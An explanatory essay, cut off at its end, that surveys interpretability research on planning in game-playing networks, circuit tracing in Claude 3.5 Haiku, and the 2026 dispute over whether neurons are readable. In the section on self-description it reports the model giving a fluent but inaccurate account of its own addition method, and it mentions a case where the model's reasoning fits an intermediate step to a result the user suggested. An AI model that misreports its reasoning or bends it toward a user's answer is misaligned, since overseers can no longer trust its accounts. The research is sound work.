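The team calls these weights plan extension kernels. Some continue a route in a straight line, and others turn it by passing the activation to a channel for a different direction. The straight kernels have larger weights, so routes mostly turn only when they can't continue straight. The kernels link "push right" on one square to the square where the box would land, so in effect they contain part of the game's rules, which nobody supplied to the network.

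If there is a wall on square 3, the box can't be pushed right from square 2, and the network marks square 2 with a negative value in the "push right" channel. The kernel that extends routes backwards from targets also carries this negative value back to square 1, which cancels the plan to push the box right. A route that begins by going down can then replace it. The network uses the same kernels to build and remove routes, and has no separate mechanism for what a programmer would call backtracking.

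When a box has two possible routes, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, and the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, both started with similar activations, but one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two competing channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

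The network usually chooses shorter routes, which its training rewards. It does so because a short route tends to connect box and target first and then suppress the alternatives, not because the channels record a route's length. The team used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilised long routes enough for the agent to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. I doubt anyone would have thought of that change without a roughly correct account of the kernels.

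The account does not explain the 21 unlabelled channels, and even the channels outside the plan affect how many levels the network solves. The neat kernels are averages of many messier ones. The network also estimates how well a level is going, and the team can only suggest that it does so by counting the active squares in the path channels. They found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks, but all were DRCs playing Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

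Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimiser, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. There is good evidence that the network searches internally, but the evidence that it has an internal goal is weaker, because it depends on treating the path activations as estimates of value, and Taufeeque's team lists several ways in which they don't behave like ordinary value estimates.

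### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. In normal play, the network works with a conventional search program that tries out continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability in one pass. Even without search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

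Nobody built a search into this network, but planning played a larger part in its training than in the Sokoban network's, because it learned to match the results of searches that an earlier version had carried out. It could have learned to do this by recognising typical patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, without considering any future move.

The team therefore chose puzzles that pattern recognition alone was unlikely to solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

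Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this by activation patching. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding a piece, in a way that changed Leela's answer a lot and the weaker network's very little. They then copied activations from the altered puzzle into the original, one square at a time. In a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, patching the square where the third move lands cut the best move's probability from 50% to 13% on average. Patching the most influential of 61 other squares cut it to about 37%.

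They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where the network needs it to choose a move. The head has 4,096 links between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only the link between these two did at least as much damage as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%, and much more than cutting the other 4,095 together. A simple probe identified the third move correctly in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

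This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. The reconstruction is much less complete than the one for Sokoban, because Jenner and colleagues don't describe how the network finds the third move. They examined only difficult positions, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, rather than, for example, capturing a sacrificed piece there. They also followed a single line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

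In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines of play. It can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and uses similar mechanisms for different distances. How far it looks ahead and how it uses the result vary greatly with the position.

### Right answers that the network discards

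A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each of Leela's layers directly to the part that chooses a move, to see what the network would have played at that stage. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

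Of the forgotten puzzles, 63.4% were still solved just before the last block of ordinary neurons, so most of the reversals happened at the end. This suggests that the network wasn't just finding the right move by luck in one of its many layers. When the team repeated the earlier tests, the third move's square was again unusually important, the same attention link mattered, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

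The network usually gives up a bold move. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The last layers seem to favour safe moves. When the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but it may not show that caution only suppresses answers the network had already found. In a general set of puzzles, the same change also led the network to solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and to fail 129 that it used to get right.

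The search that supplies Leela's training targets favored the correct move on 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so the targets did not cause the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that caution works well in the ordinary games the network trained on but carries over to rare positions where it doesn't. They have not worked out how the network implements this caution.

This result makes it harder to predict behaviour from a reconstruction. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would expect Leela to play a checkmate two of its own moves away, but about a fifth of the forgotten puzzles contain such a checkmate. An account of one mechanism has to include whatever competes with it. The same may apply to language models, one of which can choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it.

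### Teaching the network's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can test an explanation on people instead of on the network, by checking whether they can learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games. They developed a method to search AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players didn't already have. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

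The lessons contained no verbal explanation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, reports that Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers, drew on the zone of proximal development. This idea from teaching covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with a teacher's help. Взгляд's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on the same excerpt, adds that Kim first checked whether a weaker network could learn the concepts. This check is sensible because a pattern that can't be taught to another network is unlikely to help a person.

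Results from four players are enough to show that such teaching can work, but not how often it would work or for whom. All four were among the best in the world, and weaker players might learn nothing from the same positions. People also tend to improve at a type of puzzle with practice, and in such a small group it is hard to separate that improvement from learning a new idea.

Even a large and reliable improvement would leave some doubt about what the players had learned. A grandmaster might find AlphaZero's move by a different method, just as two of the addition networks can get the same answers in different ways. The players' comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the moves, but Newsroom America reports that it was hard to judge how completely. A concept is also only one part of AlphaZero's play. Someone could learn to value a certain kind of position as AlphaZero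 does without knowing how the network recognises it.

Still, the experiment measures whether knowledge taken from a network helps people play better, which the Sokoban work does not. A description of kernels may be accurate without helping anyone improve. According to Взгляд, Kim took this approach after finding in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting networks did not explain how the networks work. She gave up on describing a whole network and tried to pass on at least some of its knowledge.

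Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He finds this unacceptable because he believes the purpose of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and he calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science". His remedy resembles Kim's. He hopes that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

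Chess and science differ most in how much understanding they require. A chess player can win games with an idea learned from AlphaZero without being able to explain it, but a physicist has to explain a method to colleagues before they will accept it. Science also has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle for teaching a method.

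## Arithmetic and rhyme in a large language model

Unlike the Sokoban and chess networks, which each do one thing, a language model uses the same parameters to add numbers, write verse and format documents. To learn how it does one of these, researchers must first find the parts involved. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing these parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

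### How to build an attribution graph

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because the network stores more features than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis). The team therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks with units that are easier to label. Each unit, or feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training penalises both errors in the imitation and having many features active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any position in a text. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the passages that activate it most.

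In a smaller test model, replacing every MLP block with the transcoder left the most likely next word unchanged on only about half of the prompts. So for each prompt, the team adds error terms that correct the transcoder's mistakes at each layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values in the real model. The replacement then produces exactly the model's output on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the replacement works the same way as the model. Nobody can interpret an error term, but its size shows how much the features have missed.

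With attention fixed, the total input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up the weights along every direct route between the two. A source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, traced back from one word of the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program discards the weak ones. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and error terms and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand.

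The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tests it on the original model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The team gives most weight to changes in the model's output, because its method of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features.

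### Adding 36 and 59

For arithmetic, the researchers could check their feature labels thoroughly. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. They then traced how the model answered 36 + 59.

The graph shows the model splitting the problem into parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining features for "about 36" and "about 60" into a feature for sums near 92. Another handles only the last digits, combining a 6 and a 9 into "ends in 5". The estimate can be rough because 95 is the only number between 86 and 104 that ends in 5.

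What the team calls lookup-table features come between the features for single numbers and the features for sums. One of them, for example, is for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The network needs this intermediate step because it can't build a feature for "the sum is 5" directly from the features for single numbers. Suppose each number made a separate contribution to such a feature, which became active when the two contributions together passed a threshold. The feature would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four numbers, so the combined input for these two pairs equals the combined input for the first two. At least one of them would therefore activate the feature too, even though neither adds up to 5.

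To test the graph, the team reversed the sign of each group of features in turn.

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The model answers 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected |
| Lookup table for 6 + 9 | The probable answers spread over a range of about 5 |
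| Sum ends in 95 | The probable answers spread more widely |

Adding 9 to itself in the last digit would give the answer 98. By the same reasoning, the second intervention should have given 92 but did not, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. The results still support the division into paths, because the interventions changed the last digit but not the tens digit.

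The model also uses these features outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 + 9 active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model seems to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which a memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not explain.

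### The model's description of its own method

The team also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, with the size estimate and the last digit on separate paths.

The model could have carried in some part that the graph misses. The answer of 98 can't rule this out, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence against carrying is that reversing a last-digit feature left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, whereas in the school method the tens digit depends on the result in the ones column. The description is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5, but it replaces the estimate with carrying.

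Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learned the two abilities separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably teach carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until the sums came out right, and nothing required its explanation to match the method that training produced.

This example shows that a model can perform a task well and give a fluent, standard and inaccurate account of how it did so. It is a single sum in a small model from 2024, so it can't show how often such accounts are wrong. There is no sign of deception, which would require the model to represent its real method and report another. The model also gave this explanation after its answer. Reasoning that a model writes before answering can affect the answer, though Lindsey and colleagues found an example where the model chose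 an intermediate step to fit a result the user had suggested.

### Rules of thumb and spirals

Two other teams have studied arithmetic in openly available models, and they disagree about how to describe it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which have six to seven billion parameters each. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular last digit. Each raises the right answer's score a little, and together they make it the most likely output.

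In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to do the arithmetic. The team matched 91% of these to a rule, counting a match when the overlap between the neuron's activity and the rule exceeded 60%. Silencing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other problems. In copies of Pythia saved during training, the rules appeared gradually, and the team found no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

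Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They first examined how the models represent numbers and found a generalised spiral. Each number has a position along a line and on four circles, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Nine values describe this position, one for the line and two for each circle.

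On the circle of 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the circle of 100, the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. A small error in the angle matters more on the circle of 100, where neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, than on the circle of 10, where they are 36° apart. The model therefore has a rough sum and a reliable last digit, much like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

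Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the spiral by activation patching. Copying all of a number's activations from one run of GPT-J into another raised the right answer's score by 8.34 on average. Copying only the part that fits the spiral raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the best nine general-purpose components. They also found that attention heads bring the two numbers' spirals to the equals sign, MLP blocks 14 to 18 produce a spiral for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

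They call this the Clock algorithm, after the one that Nanda and colleagues proposed for modular addition. The evidence doesn't fully support the name. They couldn't isolate the step that turns two spirals into one, and other methods, such as Pizza, also end with a representation of the sum. They accept that Clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses together.

The accounts of rules and spirals could both be largely true. A neuron that receives a wave peaking every ten numbers, and is active only near the peaks, will look like a rule for answers with a certain last digit. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that some of their features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. Others, such as features for sums that begin with a 9, do not. Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of the mechanism. The wave formulas for GPT-J's most important neurons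 preserved about 75% of those neurons' performance, so something else may also contribute.

### Does a collection of rules count as an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. Their main reason for ruling out an algorithm is that the models make mistakes and combine rules in no particular order. But mistakes alone don't settle this, since a network could carry out a sound procedure with noisy parts. Relying on memorised facts doesn't settle it either, because children who learn to carry also memorise the sums of single digits.

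The school method differs in that it specifies how the facts fit together and works for numbers of any length. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method is closer to an algorithm than a bag of rules would be, because its parts are connected. Simple features feed into lookup tables, which feed into rough sums and then exact ones, a structure Ameisen and colleagues call a graph of heuristics. The evidence is limited to small numbers, so it doesn't show whether the models' methods work for longer ones. The openly available models treat each number in these tests as a single symbol, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models which read digits separately might work differently.

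"Estimate the size, find the last digit, and combine them" seems a fair description of an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, because it has definite steps that a person could follow. A list of neurons and their rules falls short of that until someone explains how the neurons' contributions combine, especially when they conflict. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that more rules applied to the ones it got wrong. On those problems the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support on average, but a difference that small would not help much in predicting which sums the model will get wrong.

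### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model produces text one word at a time, so it might write a line of verse without a plan and look for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph instead led back to the line break between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words, including "like", which prepares for a comparison with an animal. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

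In another test, the team suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the final word only if they did it at the line break, so it did not work simply by making the model generally more likely to say "green". They then activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the chosen word. The rest of the line usually changed to suit it. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

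This meets part of the standard Bush and colleagues set for planning in Sokoban. The model represents possible outcomes in advance, and the choice among them changes the steps it takes to reach the outcome. But Lindsey and colleagues don't explain how the model compares "rabbit" with "habit", or whether it checks that a sensible line can lead to either. They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may sometimes write a line without planning its last word.

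### Counting characters to break a line

Many documents have lines of fixed width, and a model that continues such a document has to start new lines in the right places. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word and the space before it need nine characters, so the line has to break first. This is harder for a model than for a person looking at a page, because the model's input is a sequence of word-sized symbols that don't show how many characters they contain.

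Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters so far in a line of text. They found ten features for this count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so together the features trace a continuous curve. When the team averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. This arrangement is a compromise, since 150 separate directions would use too many dimensions and a single straight line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart.

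The model infers the width of the line from earlier lines and represents it on another curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular distance, and they respond most strongly when the number of characters left falls within a certain range. Several heads with different distances make the estimate of the remaining space more precise. The model then compares that space with the length of the word it is about to write.

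Removing the directions that hold the count seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next symbol was a line break. When the researchers replaced the count with that of a shorter or longer line, they changed whether the model broke the line, and editing just the six dimensions was enough to cause this change.

The line-break study is the more complete reconstruction in one respect, because it explains what attention does, which an attribution graph leaves out. Breaking one smooth curve into many features with many links between them adds complexity, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax", but they needed the features to find the curve. They had first tried probes and patching without a graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

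T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, and a weaker one in GPT-2. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7% for the much larger GPT-2-XL, probably because their training text differed. The count was clearest in somewhat later layers than in Claude, and three dimensions usually held most of it. These results are correlational, since T-Tech did not intervene on the count. T-Tech also used only texts with 150-character lines, so the results cannot show how the models allow for different widths.

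### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs show only a small fraction of what the model does.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show what happens with 47 + 28, where a different set of features may be active. For addition, the team could study the weights between features over every two-digit sum, and most of the connections made sense. This is much harder across all text, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them, and those weights don't affect the model's behaviour.

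Fixing the attention patterns hides some of the most interesting steps. For example, when an induction head predicts "Sally" after a second "Aunt", the graph shows that the name came from an earlier "Aunt Sally", but not how the head located it. For a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers B because B is marked as correct, but omits how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

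Inactive features do not appear either, even when their inactivity is the explanation. The labels can also be wrong. Working only from example texts, the team had thought the lookup feature for 6 + 9 responded to any sum ending in 5, and they found the error only by checking all the pairs. No comparable check exists for a feature about something like refusing a request.

The transcoder may also get the right output by the wrong route. Because its features can write directly to all later layers, it may replace a long chain of steps with a shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small logical network whose true steps were known. The transcoder rewrote a calculation of several steps as a sum of one-step calculations, and the usual penalty on active features favored this. The evidence that this happens in real language models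 is preliminary, but it matters for the addition result because such an error would produce parallel paths with few steps. The interventions show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can change the last digit without changing the size, but they reveal less about how many steps each path takes.

### Replications and improvements

Anthropic's models are closed to outside researchers, so others have rebuilt the method on open models. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other groups. A free program, *circuit-tracer*, builds the graphs and runs the interventions on models that already have transcoders.

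Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a useful check on circuit tracing because researchers had already studied the task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a later year. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's graph contained features that favour large numbers and, unexpectedly, features for odd and even numbers. But its most influential feature for one of the answers promoted roughly the same years whatever the starting year was, even 62 after a start of 90. The two methods seem to break the computation into different parts, and the replication does not establish which breakdown is closer to how the network computes the answer.

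A more recent improvement concerns features that look alike. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, describes two features that are both active on the word "green" when someone asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The two differ in the later features they feed. The second leads to numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changes the answer when someone asks for the code for green.

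The team then tested whether this information helps to predict which feature matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 meant that it always put the right feature first, and guessing would score about 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds improved the score to 0.355. Even with all three kinds of information, a feature's description was a poor guide to what the feature does in a particular answer.

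## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are readable

To build their attribution graphs, the Anthropic researchers trained a second network whose units were easier to label than the model's own neurons. Much of the field had also stopped trying to read neurons directly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade other researchers that neurons were too tangled to read, published an essay arguing that they had all been wrong.

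### More features than neurons

Many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The most famous one responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, the image classifier whose curve detectors Cammarata and colleagues had rebuilt by hand.

The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues explored in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this hypothesis, a network has more features to store than it has neurons, so it assigns features to overlapping combinations of neurons. Suppose that two neurons have to carry three features, "dog", "bread" and "Tuesday". "Dog" activates the first neuron, "bread" the second, and "Tuesday" both. Three neurons in the next layer can then recover the features:

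| Present in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog = ReLU(n1 − n2) | Bread = ReLU(n2 − n1) | Tuesday = ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and bread | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works as long as only one feature is present. When a dog and bread appear together, the next layer wrongly detects Tuesday. If the two rarely appear together, the extra feature may be worth an occasional mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version that fits five concepts into two neurons by using intermediate activations such as 0.5, with the same risk of confusion. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more combinations that barely overlap.

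Someone studying neuron 1 alone would find that it responds to dogs and Tuesdays. Nothing about dogs or Tuesdays explains the pairing, and another training run might have paired dogs with bread. If real networks work like this, researchers can learn little about what a neuron is for by listing what activates it.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Neel Nanda explains in a glossary that *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes. For example, "dog" might raise the activations of two neurons, while "bread" raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. So although nobody disputes that polysemantic neurons exist, their existence doesn't show that superposition caused them.

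### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, a researcher can try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on activations recorded from the first:

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here x is the list of recorded activations, f is a much longer list of features, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training adjusts the tables E and D and the constants b and c to reduce

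|x − x̂|² + λ·(sum of the features in f).

The first part penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises activity, with a strength set by λ, so that only a few features are active at once. In the example above, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations (1, 1) from "Tuesday" alone or from "dog" plus "bread". If every feature's pattern has length 1, "Tuesday" has a total activity of about 1.41 and "dog" plus "bread" has 2, so training favours "Tuesday", the sparser option. This is usually the right answer, but the choice is not based on any check of how the original network uses the two neurons.

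In 2023 Anthropic researchers used the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found many features that looked much cleaner than the neurons. It did less well on large models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts that different teams got different features from the same model and that many features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, autoencoders can find features that score well on common automated measures, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

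### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the interpretability company Goodfire published on October 15, 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence. He had seen the images that most strongly activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one feature they might share. He decided that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point.

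This explanation extends to images that no one would expect from the label "cats and cars". According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and reports that rounded shapes push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

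The old evidence also included a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, assuming that later neurons would recover the car from the combination, as the last three columns of the table recover "Tuesday". Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit in which a feature seems to spread across unrelated neurons.

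Cammarata replaces superposition with what he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops during training, its range spreads from one thing to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by responding to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step makes sense, though the resulting mixture looks arbitrary if seen only at the end of training. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words containing "pr".

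His best evidence that the tangle is avoidable comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He finds that 99% to 100% of them are when the network is retrained with later improvements to the architecture, at the same size and on the same data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small networks one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while the large ones have separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, one would expect a neuron in a small network to respond to both cars and something unrelated.

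Some evidence supports the other side. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders can split some of the original network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. This shows that the neurons' responses have separable parts, but may not explain why those parts share a neuron. An autoencoder might also split a neuron that detects V shapes into separate cat and car features, because a photograph usually contains one or the other.

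### What the audits counted

Cammarata's figures for language models attracted the most attention. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains. Many recent language models need this distinction because their neurons multiply two quantities:

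activation = SiLU(g)·u

Both g and u are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into almost zero. When g is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86. Multiplying that by u gives an activation of about 5.7 if u is 2, and about −5.7 if u is −2. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so its negative pole adds the opposite of what its positive pole adds, and the two poles can serve different functions.

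Many reports compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain neurons automatically, which Cammarata worked on. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. For 1.7% of the neurons, the predictions matched the actual activity with a score above 0.7 out of 1.

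| Audit | Unit | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neuron | A written explanation predicts the activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neuron | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Pole | One main job, perhaps with related offshoots | About 90% |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rightly objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The figures come from different models, and the first is a share of neurons while the second is a share of poles. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons. Even a neuron with two clean poles would still look polysemantic to anyone counting whole neurons if the poles had unrelated functions.

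The newer audit of GPT-2 XL avoids the first problem by returning to the same model, and its random sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the standard changed. One neuron's strongest activations all concern the *Titanic*, but Cammarata finds that it also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Someone could recognize the main subject without being able to predict those weaker responses, so the neuron might have one main meaning by the 2026 standard and fail the 2023 test. The explanations also come from much better AI tools now, and nobody seems to have published a comparison that keeps the test fixed and changes only the tools. So the audits give good reason to think that the 1.7% figure was far too pessimistic, but they don't measure how much more readable the neurons are than researchers had thought.

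### How loose is "one main job"?

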